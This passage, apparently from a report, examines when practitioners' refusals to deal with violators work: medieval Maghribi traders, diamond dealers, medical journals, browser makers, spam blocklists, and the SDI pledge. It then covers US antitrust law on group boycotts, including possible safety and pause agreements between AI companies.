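The groups in these experiments were also small, with between four and 16 members, and most members could keep track of everyone in their group. Kamei and colleagues suggest that the balance between formal and informal penalties may differ in larger groups, which could help explain why whole societies rely on formal ones. The results probably apply best to a small specialist field or a single project team. They apply less well to employees, for the same reasons that the models of repeated dealings do.

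Comparisons within an experiment are safer to generalise than the amounts. For example, the findings that exclusion strengthens gossip and that people support an enforcer more reliably when they are penalised for not doing so do not depend on the exact number of points at stake. The voting experiments made groups choose between peer penalties and formal fines, so they left out the combination that most professionals face. A licensing board cannot stop colleagues from shunning someone, and colleagues who shun a violator can still file a complaint.

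## Cases in which practitioners refused to deal with violators

Practitioners have sometimes refused dealings worth far more than the few dollars at stake in laboratory experiments. Refusal has worked best where a few gatekeepers, such as medical journals and browser makers, controlled something violators needed and could easily check for breaches. Physicists who turned down missile-defence money in the 1980s were not gatekeepers of this kind, and the programme went on without them. Courts or a trade association worked alongside refusal in both of the merchant groups that economists often cite as proof that refusal can keep order.

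### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might ship goods to an agent in Sicily, who could steal them or lie about the price they fetched. Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that a "coalition" kept agents honest, because an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others. His evidence came from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a Fustat synagogue that included hundreds of merchants' letters.

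Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) models why merchants would avoid an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so an employer must pay him more to keep him honest.

Suppose an agent can steal 10 and his discount factor is 0.9. If he is in good standing and can always find another merchant, cheating costs him 9 times the premium he earns each season over other work, so a premium of 1.11 keeps him honest. Now suppose a merchant and agent have a one-in-five chance each season of parting for reasons unrelated to cheating. A known cheat who lost his job this way would never find another, so the job is worth only about 2.6 times the premium to him, and he needs a premium of 3.9 to stay honest. Merchants therefore avoid known cheats to save money, and nobody has to punish merchants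 who hire them.

This solves the second-order free-rider problem, but only where the person hiring is a potential victim. In the credit example, the second team served its client faithfully, so another lender that wanted an unfair model would have no reason to fear hiring that team.

The letters show that news of an accusation could spread widely. When people accused Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, he complained that no one had been repudiated as much as he had. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, he cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. Around 1040, a merchant named Ya'qub accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people became hostile and that those who owed him money conspired to keep it.

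Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged Greif's reading in 2008 and again in 2012. In the later version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, but find that it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. They also argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did. In their view, Yahya's case shows the legal system at work, and the unpaid debts belonged to his father's estate.

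Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that Yahya was liable for his father's debts and that Ya'qub had already appealed to the court several times without result. Ya'qub then threatened to publicise Yahya's conduct to Jewish communities "in east and west". Greif also counted the court cases behind his critics' claim and found only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He wrote that he had never denied that the traders used courts. Courts helped to define cheating and make it public, and they settled debts that a judge could verify.

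The evidence favors Greif on whether reputation mattered, since people who had no part in these disputes clearly responded to them. His critics have a stronger case when they doubt how much the surviving papers can show about the relative importance of courts. People did not deposit documents in the Geniza systematically, so the scarcity of court records there need not mean that lawsuits were rare. Even on Greif's account, the traders did not rely only on refusing to deal with violators.

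The cases also show how refusing to deal with someone can go wrong. Abun's troubles continued after the accusation against him had ended. Yahya's debtors profited from believing the charge against him, and the leader of the North African Jews reportedly told Yahya that Ya'qub had made such claims before.

### The diamond dealers' club

Diamonds are small, valuable and easy to hide, and dealers often sell them on 30 or 60 days' credit. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) studied how the New York Diamond Dealers Club kept buyers honest. The club had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. About 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands, so a dealer who lost access to the club was at a serious disadvantage.

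Every member signed a binding agreement to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. Members brought about 150 disputes a year; 30 to 40 went to judgment and most of the rest settled. The club officially kept the case secret if the loser paid promptly. If the loser did not comply within ten working days, the club posted the decision and the dealer's photograph in its rooms and told the other bourses, or trading clubs, in a world federation of twenty. Those bourses had agreed to enforce one another's judgments.

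Unlike ACM's confidentiality, this secrecy helped enforcement. It depended on the loser paying, and the threat of publicity gave the loser a strong reason to pay.

The club suspended members more often than it expelled them. A suspended dealer still hoped to return and so was less likely to sue than an expelled one, who had little left to lose.

New York courts supported the club's arbitration system, although Bernstein describes the industry as having rejected state-made law. The courts would refuse to hear a dispute that members had agreed to arbitrate. They could also confirm an award, which made it as enforceable as a court judgment, or set it aside if the arbitrators had broken basic rules of procedure. Winners seldom needed to go to court, partly because losers complied to keep their default from becoming public.

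The diamond club is therefore a governing body whose main penalty is refusal to deal. Its arbitrators provided a shared judgment, which scattered colleagues lack, but they did not explain their decisions, and many dealers thought they tended to compromise between the two sides. They could also be severe. When one dealer wrongly accused another of stealing a stone, they ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and donate $50,000 to charity.

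The system has weakened. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among dealers has eroded in recent years and that they have lost confidence in arbitration. Bernstein had already noted that grading certificates were letting people with little expertise enter the trade. A refusal system that depends on a stable membership can become less effective when outsiders no longer need years of contacts to compete.

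### Journals and unregistered trials

Drug companies and researchers can mislead doctors by publishing only the trials that went well. If a company runs ten trials of a useless drug and publishes only the two that look best, a doctor who reads every published paper will still get the wrong answer. A public register that lists each trial before its first patient enrols lets others see which trials went unpublished.

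In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, would refuse to consider unregistered trials for publication. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register by the start of enrolment, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The editors wrote that they spoke "only for ourselves" but encouraged other journals to follow.

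In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted the entries in the largest register, a US government database, before and after the deadline.

| Type of entry | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of treatments, registered by US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials of treatments, registered by companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
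| Trials of treatments, registered by universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Observational studies | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| Total | 13,153 | 22,714 |

The number of registered trials rose by 73 percent in less than five months, with most of the increase in the weeks around 13 September. American law already required sponsors to register some trials of drugs for serious conditions, and the largest changes were among trials the law did not cover. For example, registered company trials outside the federal system for investigational drugs rose from 77 to 1,348.

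The editors' policy probably did not cause the whole increase. Entries for observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment, rose by 58 percent, although the policy did not cover them. Some researchers may have registered to be safe, but scandals over the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had also increased public pressure for openness. The deadline also brought in a backlog of trials already in progress, but registration did not drop off after the backlog cleared. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported more than 40,000 trials in the database by April 2007, with over 200 new ones each week.

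Editors could detect a missing registration by looking for the trial's number in a submitted paper. Checking whether an entry was useful took more work. In May 2005, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues warned in *Update on Trials Registration* that the journals would not accept entries with a phrase such as "investigational drug" in place of the drug's name. Merck used such vague wording in 120 of its 132 entries that month, but in only one of 184 by October. Novartis, however, left the main outcome blank in 231 of the 239 trials it registered over the same months, although the editors had asked for that too.

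Some journals that supported prospective trial registration did not enforce it. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) examined 486 trials published between 2010 and 2015 in ten leading journals of American medical societies. Forty-seven trials, or 10 percent, were unregistered. Of the 439 registered trials, 99 were registered more than 30 days after enrolment began, and in 67 of those, researchers could already have seen some of their main results. Unregistered trials reported favourable findings more often than registered ones (89 percent against 64 percent). The editors who published these papers were second-order free riders, since each gained an attractive article while other journals bore the burden of rejecting such papers.

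Compliance is highest for the part of the rule that is easiest to check. Sule, Zhang and Basta (2025), in *Reporting of Trial Registration Numbers in Publications of Vaccine Randomized Clinical Trials*, looked at 2,174 papers published between 2017 and 2022. A registration number appeared in 98.1 percent of papers in ICMJE member journals, 91.8 percent in journals that said they followed ICMJE recommendations and 85.4 percent in other journals. But only 63.2 percent of the trials with a reported number had been registered in advance. This looks like people doing enough to meet a visible requirement while neglecting its purpose. However, most of the late trials were registered within 90 days of starting, so delay and forgetfulness may explain more of the gap than deceit does.

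Journals also have no leverage over sponsors that never intend to publish, and these are the sponsors most likely to hide bad results. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, a Swiss study, found that about 9 percent of the trials in its sample were unregistered. It cites other research in which unpublished trials were more likely than published ones to be unregistered.

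The law can cover those trials. In 2007, Congress widened the duty to register and required sponsors of many trials to report summary results, whether or not a journal published them. *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016) explains the detailed federal rule that followed nine years later. In Gopal and colleagues' sample, late registration was less common among trials of products that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. The legal duty may have helped, although companies that run such trials may also be better organised. The editors' refusal changed habits within months, and the law later covered people whom the editors could not influence.

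### Browsers and certificate authorities

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a digital certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who controls the address and then signs the certificate. Each browser uses a list of accepted authorities. If anyone else signed the certificate, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most visitors leave.

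An authority's certificates are therefore worth almost nothing to a public website unless browsers accept them. After hackers used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to create hundreds of false certificates in 2011, browser makers withdrew their trust, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. They had good reason to be strict, because any trusted authority can ordinarily issue a certificate for any website, so one careless firm endangers even sites that have never dealt with it.

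Browser makers require certificate authorities to verify applicants, follow technical rules, and disclose and correct mistakes. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, broke these rules repeatedly. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. According to HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates. Symantec put the number at 127. They disagreed partly over what counts as a breach. As Tom's Hardware's *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates* explains, Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without adequate oversight, and a certificate issued that way may still name the right owner.

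After long debate on a public developers' forum, Google decided in 2017 that its Chrome browser would stop accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also stopped trusting them. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced more than 5 million certificates, according to Vigilance Security Magazine. Website owners who had done nothing wrong had to install the replacements or their sites would stop working.

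Google's action against Entrust in 2024 was easier on customers. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes Google's security team, which cited six years of "compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from 12 November but accept older ones until they expired. Companies could also choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own machines. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive as replying that the events had "no security implications". Entrust sold its public certificate business to its competitor Sectigo early in 2025.

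The chief executive's reply points to a difference between the cases. Google penalised Entrust for a pattern of broken promises and did not need to show that anyone had used an Entrust certificate to commit a crime. A licensing board might similarly act against a doctor for keeping poor records before any patient is harmed. This approach allows earlier intervention but leaves more to the gatekeeper's judgement, and Entrust could not appeal to an independent tribunal.

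Such supervision is possible because certificate authorities now record new certificates in logs that anyone can search. A website owner can find a certificate that nobody requested, and outside researchers can spot technical errors. Nelson and Rowley (2024), writing for DigiCert, say that an authority that makes a mistake is expected to explain it, revoke the affected certificates and help others learn from it. DigiCert had an interest, since it stood to win some of Entrust's customers.

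The European Union has limited the browser makers' discretion, though law has not replaced them. A 2024 regulation, adopted partly to restrain their refusals, requires browsers to recognise a class of website certificates from providers that European governments supervise. Browsers may still take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns.

### Blocklists and the argument over who makes the rules

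Spam is cheap to send, and in the 1990s it was rarely illegal. In 1997, the engineer Paul Vixie and colleagues in California began publishing the Realtime Blackhole List, a list of internet addresses that sent spam or helped others send it. Their norm was that nobody should send bulk email to people who had not agreed to receive it. The list's operators learned of breaches from recipients' complaints and normally contacted a network before adding it.

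The list's operators could not block anyone's email themselves. Each network that used the list set its equipment to look up the address of each incoming connection and refuse the connection if the address was listed. Thousands of network operators could therefore act against the same target without meeting one another or investigating the case.

Much of the pressure fell on companies that provided spammers with internet service. Suppose a hosting company earns $10 a month from each of 1,000 ordinary customers and $500 a month from one spammer. If being put on a blocklist blocks email from all its customers and drives away 6 percent of the ordinary ones, the company loses $600 a month and does better to drop the spammer. Until it does, its innocent customers also have trouble sending email.

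The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig objected to this way of making policy in a 1998 column, *The Spam Wars*. A different list had judged the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's mail system too open to abuse, and Hewlett-Packard, which used that list, began bouncing email from the university. Lessig argued that a few self-appointed enforcers were making decisions that affected everyone, without public debate or accountability to the people whose email was blocked. He thought such decisions should be made through a process that gave those people a say.

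David Post, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law-Making in Cyberspace* (2000) that the list was a legitimate way to make rules from the bottom up. Nobody had to use it, and its maintainers had influence only while network operators trusted their judgement. If the maintainers listed people unfairly, operators could switch to another list or to none. A legislature or central internet authority would impose one answer on everybody, and its mistakes would be harder to escape.

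Post's argument depends on people being able to choose which list to use. It is convincing for a network operator, who can compare lists and switch between them in an afternoon. It is weaker for the operator's customers, who may not know that a list exists or that a message failed to arrive, and weaker still for a blocked sender, who cannot choose which list the recipient's network uses. It has also become weaker as a few large companies have come to run most people's mailboxes. Lessig's objection supports notice and appeal more than it supports legislation. The people who run a list could tell senders why they were listed and remove them quickly once they fixed the problem.

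In November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a California hosting firm whose customers controlled large numbers of hijacked computers, after a journalist sent them evidence. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, but it returned to about its old level within months as spammers found other hosts. Spam still made up most of the world's email at the end of that decade, though filtering kept much of it out of people's inboxes.

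The US CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in 2004, banned false headers and required senders to let people opt out. It was more lenient than the blocklist's norm because it allowed companies to send email to people who had never agreed to receive it. The act also left network operators free to refuse such email, and they continued to do so.

### The physicists' pledge

In March 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Many physicists thought it could not protect the population and would speed up the arms race. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. The organisers also feared that well-known universities would give the programme undeserved credibility by taking part.

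By May 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed the pledge to refuse SDI funding, including more than half the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Unlike the signatories of a general code of ethics, they had promised to give up something specific. Signing was stronger evidence of sincere objections from those who could have won SDI grants than from those in fields with no use for the money, who gave up almost nothing.

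The pledge did not stop the research. SDI's office for university science received far more proposals than it could fund, and most of the programme's money went to defence contractors and government laboratories anyway. SDI's budget rose from about $1.4 billion in the 1985 fiscal year to more than $3 billion in 1987. The signatories had promised to refuse SDI money themselves but not to shun colleagues who accepted it, so a physicist who took a grant faced no organised penalty.

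The pledge may have influenced SDI more as expert testimony than as a boycott. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, and critics could point to the thousands of experts who doubted it. But Congress was also worried about the budget deficit and arms control, and a 1987 study by the American Physical Society found that it would take at least a decade to learn whether beam weapons could work. The pledge's effect is hard to separate from these other influences. The government scaled back the plan after the Cold War and renamed the programme in 1993, by which time it had spent about $30 billion. Work on more limited missile defences continued.

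No law replaced the physicists' norm, and it is hard to see how one could have, because they were trying to stop the government from doing something Congress had authorised. The other technical cases concerned private conduct that a legislature might be persuaded to regulate.

### Gatekeepers, visibility and substitutes

| Case | Who could refuse | How easily they could see a breach | What the violator could use instead |
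|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | Merchants in a network of correspondents | With difficulty; news came by letter, and charges were hard to verify | Traders outside the network, or courts |
| Diamond dealers | 2,000 club members, and bourses abroad | Easily once arbitrators had ruled and the loser had not paid | Dealers outside the bourses, on worse terms |
| Unregistered trials | 11 journals at first, then many more | Easily for a missing number; less so for a late or vague entry | Less strict journals, or not publishing |
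| Certificate authorities | A handful of browser makers | Fairly easily, through public logs and incident reports | Almost nothing for public websites |
| Spam | Thousands of networks, guided by a few lists | Easily for spam itself; less so for who was behind it | New addresses and new hosts |
| SDI money | About 6,500 signatories | Fairly easily, since the funding was seldom secret | Other academics, contractors and government laboratories |

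The number of people who refuse matters less than how much they control of what the violator needs. The physicists had by far the most signatories of any organised refusal here, but they supplied a small part of what SDI used. Google could seriously damage a certificate authority by itself, because few website owners will buy a certificate that fails in the world's most popular browser. In the deterrence condition, *q* is the share of valuable dealings that the violator loses, so it can be close to 1 even when only one company refuses.

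A small group of gatekeepers can also agree more easily. Eleven editors could settle on a text and a date, and each could see whether the others kept to it. As more journals adopted the policy, enforcement became less consistent. Spam blocklists avoided this problem by letting thousands of people act on the judgement of a few, which is the division of labour that Hadfield and Weingast describe. But concentrated power is also easier to misuse against a competitor, which is why competition law restricts some joint refusals.

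The gatekeepers who succeeded lost little by refusing. A leading journal receives far more submissions than it can print, and a browser maker does not depend on any one certificate authority for revenue, so both could stay strict for years. A physicist who turned down a grant, however, might lose equipment, students or a promotion, and someone else would take the money. This difference matches the laboratory finding that people readily exclude those who have little to offer them.

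The credit model fits these conditions badly. A lender needs only one willing team. It does not need a journal to publish its model or a browser to accept it, and outsiders cannot see the test results. A refusal network in data science would have a better chance if it could identify an approval that every such model needs, such as that of an auditor whose sign-off investors expect, and persuade the few people who control that approval to require published tests.

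### Why famous cases mislead

These cases overrepresent notable attempts at refusal, because writers choose those and groups that fail quietly leave few records. Biologists' 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and later boycotts by AI researchers are well known partly because prominent people took part and reporters covered them. Histories would probably not mention a dozen programmers who agreed to avoid a bad employer and gave up after a month.

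Selective reporting can make refusal look much more effective than it is. Suppose practitioners try refusal in 200 cases and succeed in 20, or 10 percent. If historians write about 80 percent of the successes but only 5 percent of the failures, readers will hear of 16 successes and 9 failures, and refusal will seem to work 64 percent of the time.

Including a failure such as the physicists' pledge does not correct this, because that failure was unusually prominent. Six cases are also too few to determine which of several conditions mattered most. In the browser makers' case, there were few gatekeepers, breaches were visible and there were almost no substitutes, so it is unclear from their success whether two of these three conditions would have been enough.

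Comparisons within a single case are safer. Sule and colleagues could compare ICMJE member journals with non-members for the same kind of trial in the same years, although member journals may attract more careful researchers. A sound estimate of how often refusal works would need a list of attempts drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes. Medical editors demanded such a register for drug trials, but nobody keeps one for boycotts.

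## Exclusion used against rivals, and the law of group boycotts

Practitioners can refuse to work with their competitors as easily as with people who break a norm. American doctors refused to work with homeopaths and then chiropractors for more than a century, and many of them believed they were protecting patients. Under American competition law, known as antitrust law, joint refusals are therefore suspect. A person acting alone may usually turn down a client or colleague, but competitors who agree to do so may be running an illegal group boycott, and concern for public safety is a weak defence. In 2026 this became a serious legal obstacle to safety agreements between AI companies.

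### The rule against consulting homeopaths

Homeopaths treat an illness with tiny doses of substances that would cause similar symptoms in a healthy person, often diluted until none of the substance remains. By the 1840s they were winning well-off patients from orthodox American doctors, who called themselves "regulars". In 1847 the regulars founded the American Medical Association (AMA), and its first *Code of Ethics*, adopted that year, barred consultation with anyone whose practice rested on "an exclusive dogma, to the rejection of the accumulated experience of the profession".

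In a consultation, a second doctor examined a patient alongside the first. Under the rule, a homeopath's patient who needed a regular surgeon's opinion had to dismiss the homeopath first. The code's first article observed that a doctor faced no tribunal except their own conscience for carelessness or neglect. But a medical society could try members who consulted with homeopaths.

The AMA could not take away anyone's right to practise. Medical societies, schools and hospitals sent delegates to its meetings, and it could refuse to seat those from a society that ignored its code. Societies in turn expelled members who broke the code. One in Connecticut expelled a doctor for consulting with his wife, a homeopath. After an attacker stabbed Secretary of State William Seward in 1865, regular physicians denounced the army's surgeon general for treating him alongside his homeopathic physician. The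 Massachusetts society had homeopaths among its members and expelled several in the 1870s, after doctors elsewhere challenged its standing in the AMA. These penalties resemble the Banishment rule in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, under which a group expels both offenders and members who fail to punish them.

Doctors treated some people with orthodox training the same way. In 1858 Philadelphia's county medical society told its members not to consult with the teachers or graduates of women's medical colleges. In 1870 the AMA refused to seat delegates from a racially integrated society in Washington, DC, but seated those of a rival society that admitted no Black doctors.

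The rule's defenders had a reasonable case. A family that saw a respected surgeon at the bedside might take his presence as an endorsement of the homeopath, and two practitioners with incompatible theories of disease might have little to decide together. Austin Flint, a prominent New York physician, defended the code in *Medical Ethics and Etiquette*, arguing that a professional code is "binding on all" because it expresses the majority's view, and that it may guard against the bias of personal interest. But this code also served the regulars' personal interest. Nor was regular treatment clearly safer. Many regulars still bled patients and dosed them with calomel, a mercury compound, so a patient could well do better on a homeopath's inert pills.

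In 1882 New York's state medical society dropped its ban on consulting with homeopaths and let members consult with any legally qualified practitioner. The AMA turned away the society's delegates, and doctors loyal to the old code founded a rival state association. Some of the reformers argued that a sick person's needs should come before professional quarrels, and state law already recognised homeopaths. Money also mattered, because the ban affected some doctors' incomes more than others. Suppose a city surgeon sees 300 referred patients a year and homeopaths would send another 60. By obeying the ban, the surgeon gives up a sixth of the possible patients. A general practitioner who competes with a nearby homeopath loses nothing by obeying, and may win over the homeopath's sickest patients.

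The AMA gave up the ban in 1903. Its revised code still objected to doctors who advertised an exclusive system of medicine, but homeopaths who stopped using that label could join local societies.

Practitioners usually lose work when they refuse to deal with a violator, but they can profit if the target is a competitor. A profession may therefore be most eager to enforce the norms that the public needs least. A useful test of a refusal norm is whether the people refusing would gain customers if the target went out of business.

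### The campaign against chiropractors

Chiropractors mainly treat patients by manipulating the spine. Early chiropractors claimed that misaligned vertebrae caused most disease, a theory with no good evidence. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery, which aimed to contain and eventually eliminate chiropractic.

The American Medical Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics* (1957), which replaced the 48 sections of the old code with ten principles, already included a principle against doctors voluntarily associating professionally with anyone whose method of healing lacked a scientific basis. Within a few years of forming the committee, the AMA had called chiropractic an unscientific cult and declared it unethical for doctors to associate with chiropractors.

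Chester Wilk and four other licensed chiropractors sued the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1976. According to Judge Doyle's summary in the first appeal decision, *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, they alleged that the AMA and other medical bodies had agreed to persuade patients to stay away from chiropractors, hospitals to deny them access, and doctors to avoid all professional, research and educational contact with them.

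The AMA won at first. The trial court let it argue that its conduct had benefited the public, a ruling that a law review comment, *Professional Association Permitted to Raise Public Welfare Justification*, examined at the time. A jury found for the AMA in 1981. Two years later, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of faults in what the judge had told the jury about weighing patient care against competition. It also set a narrower test for the patient-care defence. The AMA now had to show four things:

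1. It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of patients.
2. That concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was its dominant motive.
4. It could not have met the concern in a way that restricted competition less.

In *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n* (Getzendanner, 1987), the judge heard the case without a jury and accepted that the AMA's concern was genuine and had been its main motive. Evidence about the plaintiffs' own work supported the AMA because it suggested that they improvised treatments for common symptoms. But the AMA had not shown that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that it could not have protected patients by educating the public instead.

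In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the ruling. As Judge Manion (1990) described it, the AMA had conducted an illegal boycott against chiropractors generally and the four remaining plaintiffs in particular. The court order barred the AMA from deciding for doctors whether to avoid chiropractors, though each doctor was still free to do so.

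The ruling did not endorse chiropractic. Later trials suggest that spinal manipulation helps some people with low back pain about as much as other common treatments do, but they give little support to broader claims. Doctors therefore had good reason for doubt, but the AMA's rule was far too broad. It hindered doctors who wanted to refer patients with back pain to chiropractors, and it discouraged joint research that could have shown which chiropractic treatments worked.

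### From a lone refusal to an illegal boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, applies to agreements that restrain trade, so a court first asks whether there was an agreement. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a business may ordinarily choose its customers, although a monopolist has less freedom. Ten firms can refuse the same client for the same reason, each knowing that the others have refused, without agreeing to do so. But a court can infer an agreement from indirect evidence, such as messages in which each firm offers to refuse if the rest do.

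If a court finds an agreement, it must judge it by one of two methods, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains. Under the "rule of reason", which covers most agreements between competitors, the court weighs the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and joint limits on output, are illegal "per se", and the court does not consider the justification for them. Group boycotts can fall under either method. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has mainly reserved per se treatment for boycotters who have market power or control something that a competitor needs.

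In an older case, the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers, ran something very like a refusal network. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild used a private tribunal to decide what counted as a copy, kept red cards on disobedient shops and fined members who supplied them. It thus solved both of Hadfield and Weingast's problems by giving members a shared classification and a reason to punish. In 1941 the Supreme Court held the scheme illegal, whether or not copying was wrong.

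In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had staged a boycott for a sympathetic cause. About 100 lawyers regularly defended poor people accused of crimes in Washington, DC, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city raised the fees, which it soon did. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. It still held the boycott illegal per se, because competitors had jointly withheld their services to get a higher price.

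*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) matters most to technical professions because the unlawful agreement was part of a code of ethics. The society barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A profession can still have ethical rules that promote competition, such as a ban on deceiving clients, but it cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

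Political boycotts get more protection. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. A state court ordered them to pay more than $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. Unlike the residents, the Washington lawyers were sellers who wanted higher pay. A refusal by data scientists who want a change in the law and gain nothing from it would be closer to the residents' boycott. It is unclear how courts would treat sellers who refuse a client on ethical grounds and ask for no money.

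Official status does not automatically protect practitioners from antitrust law either. North Carolina's dental board consisted of six practising dentists, a dental hygienist and one member of the public. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth-whitening services, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop, and most left the market. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A state official who is not a competitor must be able to review the substance of the board's decisions and veto or change them. Whether someone without a stake in the result can overrule a decision may therefore matter more than whether peers or a formal board made it.

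### Three invented refusals

The same concern can lead to a safe refusal or a risky one, depending on what the people involved say to each other.

| Refusal | Lower legal risk | Higher legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers turn down a client | Each reads the plans and decides alone | They promise one another to refuse, or hold out for higher fees |
| A society warns about firms | It publishes evidence and lets members decide | It penalises members who deal with those firms |
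| AI companies cut off a customer | Each applies its own terms of use | They agree to act together, and the customer is also a competitor |

Suppose a mining company wants a waste dam built without an independent safety review, and ten consulting engineers each independently decline. None has broken antitrust law, even if all ten relied on the same published standard. If they meet and promise one another to refuse, they have made an agreement. A court might well judge it under the rule of reason, since the mine is not their competitor, but the engineers would struggle to defend it on safety grounds. If they jointly offer to design the dam for a 20 percent higher fee, their case looks like that of the Washington lawyers.

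Employees may have more freedom than consultants, because American labour law exempts much collective action by workers over their jobs. The exemption generally does not cover independent businesses and may not cover every refusal on ethical grounds.

An engineering society could safely circulate a list of software firms whose products have failed safety tests if it published accurate results, explained the tests and let members draw their own conclusions. It would take a much greater risk if it told members to avoid the listed firms and expelled those who did not. It would also have to be careful about who wrote the list. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on an ASME committee had helped issue a letter suggesting that a new boiler safety device was dangerous. One of them worked for the leading seller of competing devices, whose salesmen then used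 the letter against the new device's maker. The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable.

Finally, suppose three AI companies learn that a customer is removing the safeguards from their models and reselling access to criminals. Each company may close the customer's account under its own terms, but if the three agree not to supply the customer, they have formed a group boycott. The boycott harms the customer most when no comparable model is available elsewhere. That lack of substitutes made refusal effective in the certificate case, but here it would also be evidence of market power. If the customer were developing a rival model, the companies would find it very hard to show that safety was their real concern.

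The medical editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials also looks like an agreement, but a much less worrying one, because it did not shut out competing journals and anyone could meet the requirement by filling in a form.

### Safety agreements between AI companies

AI companies have a reason to want agreements to slow down, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure. It is higher if each signs a contract with a shared auditor, because one company's failed test would then restrict another's output. A formal agreement to pause might be illegal per se. Commitments, notices, verification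 and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities would largely remove this problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors.

Lawyers' caution may discourage companies from even talking to each other. Companies might want to discuss distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, even if they have not agreed to slow down. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as testifying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed antitrust concerns. The article's writers have a stake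 in this explanation because they helped develop a bill on the subject, but they acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

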